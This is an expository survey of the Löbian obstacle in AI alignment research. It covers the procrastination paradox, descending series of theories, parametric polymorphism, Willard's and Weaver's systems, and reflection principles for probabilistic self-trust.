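*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later LessWrong post, accepts the mathematics but denies that it obstructs an agent. The symbols of a formal logic L have no meaning until something connects them with objects in the world. Whether the theorems of L are true depends on that connection, which no proof inside L can guarantee. For example, a chess program whose rules leave out castling can reason flawlessly from those rules and still be wrong about what its opponent may do. The post compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, the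 observation that pure logic cannot justify our expectations about the world.

People reason despite Hume's problem, and the post argues that agents can too. An agent must believe that L is sound, but it holds this belief outside L, as an assumption about how its proofs apply to its surroundings. It will then accept a proof in L from any source as readily as its own, and can leave the search for proofs to a subordinate with more computing power. If a conclusion turns out to be false, the agent can revise L, the connection between L and the world, or its confidence in either.

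Abram Demski asked in the comments what the agent does with this belief. If the designer adds "L is sound" to L as an axiom, the result is a stronger logic that asserts that L is sound but not that it is sound itself. The post had warned that this addition would produce an inconsistency. Demski pointed out that only adding "L together with this very belief is sound" would do so, and the author agreed. If the designer adds no axiom, Demski argued, the agent has the belief "in its back pocket" and the proofs in the original paper go through unchanged.

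The author replied that the agent does not have to change its reasoning, only stop demanding a proof that L is sound, and that both parent and successor can then act on proofs in L. Demski argued that if the parent also acts only on proofs in L, it cannot approve the successor, because it cannot prove in L that building the successor is good, and that if the parent may use a stronger logic but the successor may not, the parent has made its successor weaker than itself.

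Each of them is right about a different version of the register example. If a subordinate finds suitable numbers and hands the parent a proof of Good(2, 6), the parent can check the proof and write the numbers itself, without any soundness axiom. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, so this is a useful way to delegate, and the post describes it correctly. But if the successor will write to the registers itself, and the parent must erase its own code to make room for it, the parent has to decide before the proof exists. It will not be there to check the proof later, so its willingness to accept proofs it has seen does not settle the decision.

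The two sides also use different definitions of trust. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *tiling agents*, trust between agents with the same axioms comes from a formal proof that any later agent's conclusions will be true. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* rejects such definitions because they imply that an agent does not trust itself, even though it acts on its own conclusions all the time. Demski preferred a practical test, by which an agent trusts another if it willingly relies on the other for critical tasks. The agents in the paper fail this test even with their own future selves, which Demski blamed on their design. He later wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and that the original paper says only that Löb's theorem seems to present an obstacle.

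The post is right that an agent can rely on a logic without asserting that it is sound. The agents in the paper already do this, since each acts on its own proofs without an axiom that those proofs are reliable. The obstacle arises because building a successor is also an action, and the agents' rule requires a proof that an action is good before they take it. The post does not change this rule, so it avoids the obstacle only by using "trust" to mean something easier, namely accepting a proof the agent already has.

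Demski considered a more radical reading, in which logic is only a tool and another process, perhaps a learning system, decides when to rely on it. He thought this was a legitimate response to the obstacle, but it means giving up on describing the agent's decisions with logic, and it doesn't explain why the other process should be trustworthy.

A designer could also keep the logic and change the rule for acting, so that an agent may build any successor that provably follows the same rule, with no proof required that the results will be good. Every agent in the line would write to the registers only after proving in L that the numbers were good. If L is sound, no agent would ever lose the $1,000, however long the line became. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, reports the related idea that basic tiling seems to work if an agent proves that proofs of safety will exist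 in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor notes that someone suggested this 13 years earlier.

Such a permission adds less risk than one might expect. If L did prove that 3 × 5 = 12, the parent could find that proof and make the same serious mistake itself, although a faster successor would be more likely to find it first. But the agent has no reason of its own to follow the new rule. It can build successors that fit the pattern its designer specified, but it cannot judge whether that pattern is good or use the permission to move to a better logic.

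## The procrastination paradox and the partial solutions, 2012 to 2015

The Löbian obstacle keeps an agent from trusting a good successor enough to approve it. A remedy must also avoid giving the agent so much trust that it can leave a task to its successors forever. Yudkowsky described this second failure, the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 technical report, and Fallenstein and Soares examined it in their 2014 paper on self-reference.

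### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares's agent makes one observation and then takes one action, which may change the agent's own code. A *fallback policy* gives a default action for each observation. The *suggester*, which can be any program, proposes another action and supplies a proof in a theory T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The *verifier* checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

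This design lets people use a clever program without fully trusting it. They may not know how to write a policy that solves the world's most serious problems, but they can write a default policy of "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester may find a better policy, and as long as T's theorems are true, it cannot make the agent do worse than the default.

Suppose the suggester proposes a new agent of the same design, whose verifier uses a theory T′. To justify the change, the suggester has to prove three things.

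1. The action really installs the new agent.
2. The new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old default.
3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the new default, then it is.

The agent may be able to establish lines 1 and 2 by studying its surroundings. Line 3 follows from the soundness schema for T′. If T′ is T itself, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove line 3 for every action only if it already proves that every action is at least as good as the new default, in which case the new default would be the worst possible policy.

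### The button that nobody presses

Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code. An agent that trusts its own future reasoning can argue as follows.

1. *If I wait now, then at the next step I will either press the button or wait again.*
2. *If I press it then, I achieve my goal.*
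3. *If I wait again, I will have proved that somebody will press the button later.* The agent's rule allows it to wait only if it has such a proof.
4. *Whatever I will have proved is true, so somebody will press the button.* This is self-trust.
5. *Either way, somebody will press the button, so I may wait.*

The agent waits, and at the next step it repeats the argument and waits again. Nobody ever presses the button, although the agent believes at every step that somebody will.

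A known deadline would make the reasoning safe. If the button stopped working after step 100, an agent at step 100 could not put the task off, so it would press the button. An agent at step 99 could rely on this and wait. Without a deadline, each proof relies on a later proof, and no agent has to act.

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the example by assigning pressing a utility of 1 and waiting the utility of whatever the next version does. The agent presses by default. If T proves its own soundness schema, it also proves that waiting is as good as pressing. Such a theory is inconsistent, but the problem is not limited to inconsistent theories. The informal argument assumes only enough trust in the successor, and versions of it also apply to consistent systems.

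An agent that uses ZFC takes the default action and presses the button, because ZFC does not prove its own soundness schema and the agent therefore cannot justify line 4. Fallenstein and Soares accordingly describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". Without the soundness schema, the agent cannot approve a safe successor, but it also cannot leave the button for a successor to press.

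### A series of theories with no last member

On the ladder of soundness axioms, each successor uses a lower rung, so every line of agents comes to an end. One way to avoid this is an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory trusts the next, meaning that it proves the next theory's soundness schema. An agent using T₀ could build one using T₁, which could build one using T₂, and so on. In the simplest version, Tₙ is PA plus all axioms of this form:

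for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The definition looks circular because it defines each theory in terms of the next, and there is no last one. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one series fits such a definition. But every theory in that series is inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent". PA can carry out the following argument.

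1. *Suppose that PA proves X.* Then every Tₙ proves X, because every Tₙ contains PA.
2. *Every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.* This is part of what X says.
3. *Every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.* This follows from the soundness axiom for 0 = 1.
4. *Every Tₙ is inconsistent.* Lines 2 and 3 give each theory a contradiction.

PA therefore proves "if □X, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Since PA is sound, X is true.

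This argument requires PA to prove line 3 for all n at once. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result. A program can list an endless series of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. But if the theories in such a series are consistent, PA cannot prove that each proves the next consistent.

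### Herreshoff's conditional trust

Marcello Herreshoff's series has this property because each theory's trust depends on a condition. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Tₙ is now PA plus all axioms of this form:

if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and a calculation proves it for any particular n. For example, T₅ can prove that 5 does not code a contradiction, and it then trusts T₆. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. PA therefore cannot prove line 3 of the argument above.

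To show that these theories are consistent, we first ask what would happen if ZF were not.

1. *Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction.* Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can check this.
2. *Tₙ proves only what PA proves.* Its extra axioms have a false "if" part, so they add nothing.
3. *T₀ is equivalent to rung n of the ladder.* Tₙ₋₁ trusts a theory equivalent to PA, which puts it on rung 1, Tₙ₋₂ is on rung 2, and so on up to T₀.
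4. *T₀ is consistent.* ZF proves that every rung is consistent.

ZF can carry out this whole argument, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove this and would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent too.

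The drawback is that every theory in the series proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let Z be the sentence "every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves Z. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent. The rest of the argument, carried out in Tₙ, has two cases. If ψ(n) is true, Tₙ₊₁'s proof can be trusted, so ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) is false, n codes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is inconsistent. PA therefore proves "if PA proves Z, then Z", so by Löb's theorem PA proves Z.

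This is the button argument with "n encodes a contradiction" in place of "I press the button at step n". A sequence of agents using these theories also procrastinates over a real button. Agent n believes that some later number m encodes a contradiction in ZF. Agent m could then reason only in PA, so it would either press the button or have a proof in PA that a later agent will press it. Agent n trusts PA, so it concludes that some later agent will press the button and waits. If ZF is consistent, no such m exists, and every agent that finds this argument waits.

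The logician Albert Visser used nearly the same method to build a series of consistent theories that trust one another, as Łełyk and Walsh recount. His theories also prove false statements.

### Safety for an unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented in their 2013 paper, lets every generation use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works on many types of data. The theory, here called K, adds to PA a symbol κ for an unknown whole number. For every formula φ, it has this axiom:

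if κ > 0, then for every x, if K proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

K can therefore trust its own proofs after lowering κ by one. If K proves that a reactor will stay safe for κ hours, the axiom guarantees safety for κ − 1 hours. An agent using K may act only if it proves that its action keeps things safe for the next κ steps.

Suppose κ is 2. The parent spends step 1 building a successor, so it has to guarantee that steps 1 and 2 are safe. It checks step 1 itself. The successor takes over at step 2 and acts only on a proof of safety for κ steps, which would cover steps 2 and 3. The parent has to lower κ by one before relying on that proof, so it can conclude only that step 2 will be safe, but this and its own check of step 1 are all it needs. The successor can guarantee steps 2 and 3 in the same way, by checking step 2 and relying on its own successor for step 3.

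The argument works for any value of κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to guarantee. Otherwise, the parent checks one step and takes the other κ − 1 on trust. The parent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule, and that successor can approve another, without end.

An induction on the value of κ shows that K is sound.

- **κ = 0.** The axioms of PA are true. The trust axioms are also true, because their "if" part, κ > 0, is false. So every theorem of K is true when κ is 0.
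- **From k to k + 1.** Suppose that every theorem of K is true when κ is k. When κ is k + 1, the trust axioms state that K's theorems are true with k in place of κ, which is just what we supposed. So the axioms are true when κ is k + 1, and the theorems are too.

If K proves "this action keeps things safe for κ steps", the claim is true for every number of steps, so the action keeps things safe forever.

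The agent also presses the button. Its goal would have to be something like "if κ > 0, somebody presses the button within κ steps". A plan that the agent can prove successful has to succeed when κ is 1, which means pressing the button at once. This method suits goals that divide into steps, but an agent that may reasonably take its time before choosing a deadline is much harder to describe this way.

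The agent's beliefs are strange, however. It cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, because K would then prove its own consistency. It believes only that if κ > 0, its theory is consistent. It also believes that κ is a definite finite number, and does not care what happens after κ steps. For all it knows, its descendants will act on a contradiction after that. It keeps the world safe forever only because it never learns when it could stop. If somebody added the axiom κ = 5, the agent would no longer need to guarantee anything after step 5.

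### A series of sound theories

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found an endless series whose axioms are all true. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps Herreshoff's condition, now about contradictions in ZFC, but makes each theory assert only that the next is consistent. Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

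if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The proof of consistency is almost the same as Herreshoff's. If n were the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC, Tₙ would be equivalent to PA, Tₙ₋₁ to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on up to T₀, and ZFC proves that all of these are consistent. Consistency implies that the theories are sound, because the only axiom each one adds to PA is true if the next theory is consistent. Herreshoff's axioms are stronger, and some of them are false.

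The trust this gives an agent covers universal claims but not existence claims. A *universal claim* has the form "every x has P" and an *existence claim* has the form "some x has P", where P is a property that a calculation can settle for any given number. Tₙ proves that every universal claim provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. If such a claim were false, PA could verify a counterexample, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent because it contains PA. The theories do not come to prove that ZFC is inconsistent, since this is an existence claim.

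An agent can use these theories to keep the world safe, because "at every time t, the world still exists" is a universal claim if a computer could simulate the world up to any given time. But the agent cannot leave the button to a successor merely because the successor will have proved that somebody will press it, since "somebody will press the button" is an existence claim.

Each successor still gets a slightly weaker theory. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, because Tₙ₊₁'s extra axiom is a universal claim that Tₙ also proves. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ itself does not prove. But a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on the theories can all justify induction equally far along the ordinals. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories match PA in this respect, but had not had time to check.

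Relying on ZFC is less risky than it seems. If ZFC did contain a contradiction, the theories would still be sound, and the line of agents could continue for as many generations as the number that encodes the first contradiction. Fallenstein also shows that ψ(n) can refer to contradictions in T₀ itself. A person then only has to believe that PA is consistent, that PA plus "PA is consistent" is consistent, and so on.

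### Expected utility as a universal claim

An agent that compares expected utilities has to add up an endless future, which no finite calculation can do. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this difficulty by giving later steps less weight. Let uₜ(a) be the utility, between 0 and 1, that action a brings at step t, and let γₜ be the weight of that step. The weights add up to a finite number c. The action a is at least as good as the default d if

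γ₀u₀(a) + γ₁u₁(a) + … ≥ γ₀u₀(d) + γ₁u₁(d) + …

This is equivalent to saying that for all S and T,

(a's weighted utility up to step S) + (all the weight after S) ≥ (d's weighted utility up to step T).

The left side is the most a can earn in total, given its first steps, and the right side is the least d can earn. The weight after S is c minus the weights already used, so if the utilities, the weights and c are all fractions that a program can compute, each comparison takes a finite calculation. The whole statement is then a universal claim.

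If the proposed action a is worse than the default d, comparing them over finitely many steps is enough to show it. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... The default earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, for a total of 1/2. The proposed action earns 1 only at the second step, for a total of 1/4. After four steps, the remaining weight is 1/16, so the proposed action can earn at most 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, which is less than 1/2.

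These weights change the agent's goal so that delay lowers its score, which gives it a reason to press the button promptly. If it earns 1 at every step from the press onwards, pressing at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2. Fallenstein and Soares state, without giving the full proof, that such an agent can justify an endless series of rewrites.

### The limit on sound theories

No program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories that trust one another on every statement. This follows from a theorem about 2-consistent theories by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh, which Łełyk and Walsh recount and extend. A theory is *2-consistent* if it doesn't contradict any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a calculation can check the rest for any given x and y. Every sound theory is 2-consistent, and a theory that trusts another on every statement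 proves that the other is 2-consistent.

Let D be the statement "some program lists an infinite sequence of theories containing PA, the first of which is 2-consistent and each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent". The following argument works in PA + D.

1. *Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be such a series.* D guarantees that there is one.
2. *T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent.*
3. *T₀ stays consistent if we add the fact that each later theory proves the next 2-consistent.* This fact has the form "for every n there is a proof …", and T₀ is 2-consistent.
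4. *With this addition, T₀ proves D.* The series T₁, T₂, … is an example of what D describes.
5. *PA + D is consistent.* T₀ contains PA, so a contradiction in PA + D would also be a contradiction in the theory from line 4.

PA + D thus proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

Some trust beyond universal claims is still possible. Łełyk and Walsh report an endless series of theories in which each proves that the next one's provable existence claims are true, and all the existence claims these theories prove are in fact true. If an agent with such a theory waits because it has proved that somebody will press the button, then somebody will. They also construct series with stronger kinds of trust, but no program can list these, so a program could not use one to look up its successor's theory.

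### Willard's self-verifying arithmetics

Another way to avoid Gödel's theorem is to use a theory that does not contain PA. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, studied consistent arithmetics that prove their own consistency. Any theory will prove its own consistency if we add the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms together with this sentence". Adding this axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, but Willard found weaker theories that remain consistent.

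His theories start with operations that never produce a number larger than their inputs, such as subtraction, division and logarithms. They can still express x + y = z as z − y = x, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Some do not prove that every two numbers have a sum, and one does not even prove that every number has a next number. This blocks the usual derivation of Gödel's theorem, which requires a theory to prove that longer proofs, with larger code numbers, can be built from shorter ones.

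The more a theory can prove about its own consistency, the less arithmetic it can contain. A theory that gives up only multiplication can prove that no contradiction arises from restricted proofs, roughly those without intermediate lemmas. If it also gives up addition, it can prove the same for ordinary proofs. Willard cites results by Pavel Pudlák and Solovay that leave little room for improvement. Solovay's result, for example, shows that no theory of this kind can prove both its own consistency for ordinary proofs and that every number has a next one.

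Löb's theorem rules out the full soundness schema, so Willard replaces it with a **tangibility reflection principle**. Under this principle, if the theory proves a statement, the statement holds when its "for every" ranges only over numbers up to x, where x is not too close to the largest numbers the theory can prove to exist. An existence claim contains no "for every", so the theory can infer it without restriction from the fact that it has a proof. Fallenstein's series instead gives complete trust on universal claims.

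Willard offers this as a partial explanation of how people find the energy and desire to prove theorems when they cannot prove their own reasoning consistent. In his account, they can assume that what they prove holds for numbers of reasonable size. That may be enough for a person doing arithmetic, but it is a poor basis for a self-modifying agent, because a program that cannot prove that every time step has a next one would struggle to show that a successor agent will stay safe indefinitely.

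### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, keeps PA and adds a second notion of justification. He considers a machine that may take a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. Like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents, it cannot act on another machine's report of a proof, or conclude "for every n, C(n)" from the fact that each separate C(n) is provable. It can also fail to act in two other situations:

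- The machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.
- The machine has proved "A or □A" but neither half of it. Weaver credits this case to Cameron Freer.

Letting the machine act on □A as well as on A handles the cases of another machine's report and the very long proof, but not Freer's case or general statements such as "for every n, C(n)". Weaver also shows that no consistent theory of the usual kind that contains PA can always infer "for every n, C(n)" from "every C(n) is provable". Any such theory proves that, for every n, it can prove that n does not code a contradiction. If it could always make this inference, it would prove its own consistency. No repair can therefore fully meet Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that general beliefs agree with beliefs about particular cases.

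Weaver instead introduces a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. One of his axioms is "if A, then A is assertible". He leaves out the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", because adopting it would mean accepting every justification as sound, including those that use the converse itself. He also gives up, for sentences about assertibility, the law that either a sentence or its negation holds. The resulting theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each proof step preserves assertibility.

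He then adds a *box rule*, which lets the machine take an action if the sentence permitting it is assertible. In Freer's case, the machine reasons that A is assertible if A holds or if A is provable. It concludes that A is assertible, and it acts.

The rule is safe if the original theory is sound, since the machine then never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because a machine that starts with PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. It can then prove that everything is assertible, so the box rule permits any action.

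Delegation is harder because an agent has to approve a second agent's judgements before seeing them. Weaver suggests that the second agent could be limited to proving theorems, not acting. For agents that do act, he adds unknown numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. To act, agent 1 needs a proof that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). Agent 2 will act only on a proof that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over. Agent 1 knows that whatever agent 2 proves is assertible, which adds one level and gives the κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ levels that agent 1 needs.

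No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because they would have to decrease forever. But any proof uses only finitely many of the equations, so they do not produce a contradiction. Weaver calls the construction nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard solution. His derivation also works for any goal, including pressing the button. If every agent can press the button as a last resort, each may activate the next without anyone ever pressing it. Each agent has proved only that a press is assertible many times over, which in this theory does not guarantee that a press happens.

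A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, changes the logic more drastically, so that a contradiction no longer implies every sentence. One commenter asked when an agent's proof that an action will achieve its goal guarantees that the action actually will, since the procrastination paradox shows that an agent can have such a proof and still fail. The proposal's author agreed with another commenter that the agents need a stricter rule for acting, because otherwise they would be willing to take actions they can prove will fail.

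### Trust that depends on the order of search

In some situations, agents that use PA can trust one another without any new axioms. One example is an endless line of agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each can quit, which yields a utility of 0, explode, which yields −10, or continue. If agent n continues, it receives 1/2ⁿ plus the utility that the next agent's choice yields. When all the agents continue, agent 0 receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Each agent checks claims of the form "this action yields at least u", starting with the highest u, and takes the first action for which PA proves the claim.

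Suppose each agent's list begins with a claim about continuing that is true if all the later agents continue. For agent 0, this might be "continuing yields at least 1.9". If PA proves that all the agents continue, it also proves the first claim on every list, so all the agents do continue. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that all the agents continue, then they do". Löb's theorem, which usually prevents trust, then implies that PA proves they all continue.

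Suppose that agent 1's list begins with the false claim "exploding pays at least −9". Agent 1 will explode only if PA proves this claim, which would make PA inconsistent. Agent 0 cannot rule out that inconsistency, so it cannot prove that continuing pays more than −9. When it reaches the claim "quitting pays at least 0", it quits, even though agent 1 would never have exploded. The agents can therefore lose trust in one another because of the order in which they consider their options.

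### The repairs compared

None of the repairs meets all four of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirements while avoiding the paradox. Demski and colleagues later cited the obstacles Löb's theorem creates for proof-based agents and turned to agents that maximise expected utility.

| Repair | Endless line of successors | General beliefs agree with particular ones | Approves its own code | Relies on calculations made elsewhere | Avoids procrastination |
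|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of soundness axioms | No | Only for proofs on lower rungs | No | Only those on lower rungs | Yes |
| Herreshoff's series | Yes | Only for proofs in later theories | Only a version with the next theory | Only those in later theories | No |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals that divide into steps | Only with κ lowered by one | Yes | Only with κ lowered by one | Yes |
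| Fallenstein's sound series | Yes, for goals that are universal claims | Only for universal claims proved in later theories | Only a version with the next theory | Only universal claims proved in later theories | Yes |
| Weaver's assertibility | Yes, with the unknown numbers κ₁, κ₂, … | Yes, when choosing single actions | Only a version with the next κ | Yes, when choosing single actions | No |

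## Trust in probabilities instead of proofs, 1984 to 2026

An agent that acts on proofs has either proved a statement or not, whereas an agent with degrees of belief can be 99 per cent confident in its successor's conclusions without asserting that all of them are true. Whether this helps depends on how an agent's present probabilities should relate to its future ones, a question philosophers were debating two decades before anyone applied it to self-modifying machines.

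### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for people who think about their own future opinions. Let P_now(A) be the probability you give a claim A today, and P_later(A) the probability you will give it at some later time. His **reflection principle** requires that, for every number r,

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r,

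where the bar means "given that". If you learned that tomorrow morning you will think rain 80 per cent likely, you should think it 80 per cent likely now. This is self-trust in degrees, and it plays the part that the soundness schema plays for proofs.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book argument, as Green and Hitchcock recount in *Reflections on reflection* (1994). A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that tomorrow she will give a claim A a probability of 0.4. If her probability for A today, conditional on that happening, is 0.7, she violates the principle.

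1. *Today a bookmaker sells Ann a ticket for 70 cents.* It pays $1 if A is true, and he will refund the price if her probability tomorrow is not 0.4.
2. *They also make an even bet of 15 cents.* Ann wins it if her probability tomorrow is 0.4.
3. *If her probability tomorrow is 0.4, she sells the ticket back for 40 cents.* She loses 30 cents on the ticket and wins 15 on the side bet.
4. *If it is anything else, she gets her refund.* She then loses 15 cents on the side bet.

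Ann loses 15 cents either way, although each price was fair by her own opinion at the time.

The principle nevertheless gives absurd advice in some cases. Suppose you expect somebody to slip you a drug tonight that will make you 99 per cent confident that you can fly. The principle tells you to be 99 per cent confident now that you can fly, given that the drug works. Forgetting causes the same problem. Suppose you are certain that you are eating spaghetti tonight. In a year you will have forgotten this meal and will give it a probability of 10 per cent, because you eat spaghetti one evening in ten. The principle tells you to adopt that probability now, even though forgetting the meal later is no reason to doubt what you are eating.

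Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would rob him of his judgement. In the same paper, he defended a more general principle without relying on Dutch books. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning and other favourable changes of belief, which would exclude changes caused by the drug.

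The betting argument does not distinguish favourable changes from unfavourable ones. A bookmaker could also profit from somebody who expects the drug, by trading with them before and after it takes effect, or from two business partners who disagree and share a bank account, by trading with each of them. A guaranteed loss shows that two sets of opinions conflict, but not that the earlier set is wrong. Ulysses solved his problem by having his crew tie him to the mast, which kept his later self from acting.

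### An agent about to be rewritten

Where the principle does apply, it gives an agent a reason to rely on choices it cannot foresee, as the Vingean principle requires. Suppose one of two pumps is faulty and an agent can replace only one. The agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that pump 1 is faulty. It could also install a successor that has time to study the maintenance records. It expects the successor to put that chance at either 90 per cent or 30 per cent, and considers the two outcomes equally likely.

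If the agent chooses now, it replaces the right pump with probability 0.6. A successor that is 90 per cent confident that pump 1 is the right one to replace will replace it, and one that is 30 per cent confident will replace pump 2. By the reflection principle, the agent accepts that these choices would be right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. It therefore prefers to leave the choice to the successor, even though it doesn't know which pump the successor will pick.

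To use this argument, the agent has to know that the rewrite is more like studying the records than like taking the drug. A rewrite could be like both if the new version reasons faster but has lost some of the old one's data. The reflection principle describes what it means to trust the new version's beliefs, but the agent still needs a reason to think the new version deserves that trust.

Even an agent that only ever learns cannot satisfy the principle for every sentence, because fixed-point sentences can be written about probabilities as well as beliefs. Let A be "tomorrow I will give A a probability below 0.5". Given that tomorrow's probability will be 0.6, A is false, so today's probability should be 0, not the 0.6 that the principle requires. Given that it will be 0.4, A is true, so today's probability should be 1, not 0.4. The same conflict arises for every value of r.

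### Probabilities that describe themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found a way to accommodate such sentences by allowing a very small error. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result, later titled "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. Such a language can still contain a name for the probabilities of its own sentences.

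We start with a theory T such as ZFC and add a symbol Prob to its language. An assignment P gives every sentence φ of the enlarged language a probability P(φ), and the expression Prob(φ) inside the language is meant to refer to that number. The assignment must be *coherent*, meaning that it gives probability 1 to logical truths and the theorems of T, gives 0 to contradictions, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for any φ and ψ.

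Nothing so far makes P right about itself, since a coherent P could give φ probability 1 and also be certain that Prob(φ) is 0. The paper therefore adds a **reflection scheme**. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

If P assigns φ probability 0.62, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that Prob(φ) lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also to the statement that Prob(φ) lies between 0.6199 and 0.6201. It need not assign probability 1 to the statement that Prob(φ) is exactly 0.62.

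*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why the scheme holds in only one direction. Let G be the sentence "Prob(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the scheme would require P to assign probability 1 to "Prob(G) < 1". That sentence is G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be 1, which means that P assigns probability 1 to "Prob(G) < 1". If the converse of the scheme also held, P(G) would then have to be below 1, which is again a contradiction. A slightly weaker converse does hold. If P assigns any positive probability to "a ≤ Prob(φ) ≤ b", then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

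Now take the sentence H, "Prob(H) < 0.3", which means that P gives H a probability below 0.3. If P(H) were below 0.3, P would give probability 1 to "Prob(H) < 0.3", which is H itself. If P(H) were above 0.3, P would give probability 1 to "Prob(H) > 0.3", and so probability 0 to H. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) is exactly 0.3. P gives probability 1 to Prob(H) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and probability 0.3 to Prob(H) being below 0.3 by less than any positive rational number.

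### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani.

1. *Collect all the coherent assignments.* Any mixture of two of them is also coherent, and so is the limit of any convergent series of them.
2. *Describe each assignment.* The description of P contains every true statement about it of the form a < Prob(φ) < b.
3. *Link each assignment P to those that believe its description.* These are the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything in the description. There is always at least one.
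4. *Find an assignment linked to itself.* Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists. It believes its own description, as the reflection scheme requires.

A graph for H shows why the open intervals matter. The horizontal axis shows the value that a description gives for H, and the vertical axis shows the values that the linked assignments can give it. To the left of 0.3, H is certainly true, so the graph is at 1. To the right, H is certainly false, so the graph is at 0. At exactly 0.3, the description contains only open intervals around 0.3, which don't settle whether Prob(H) is just below 0.3. The linked assignments can therefore give H any value from 0 to 1, and the graph becomes a vertical line that crosses the diagonal, where the two values are equal, at 0.3. If descriptions could contain exact values, H would be false at 0.3, and the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without touching the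 diagonal.

Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead uses a language that may express only a range of probabilities for some sentences, such as "at least 0 and at most 1". MIRI's draft objects to the related practice of leaving sentences without a truth value, because many non-paradoxical sentences then lack one too.

### The limits of the probabilistic logic

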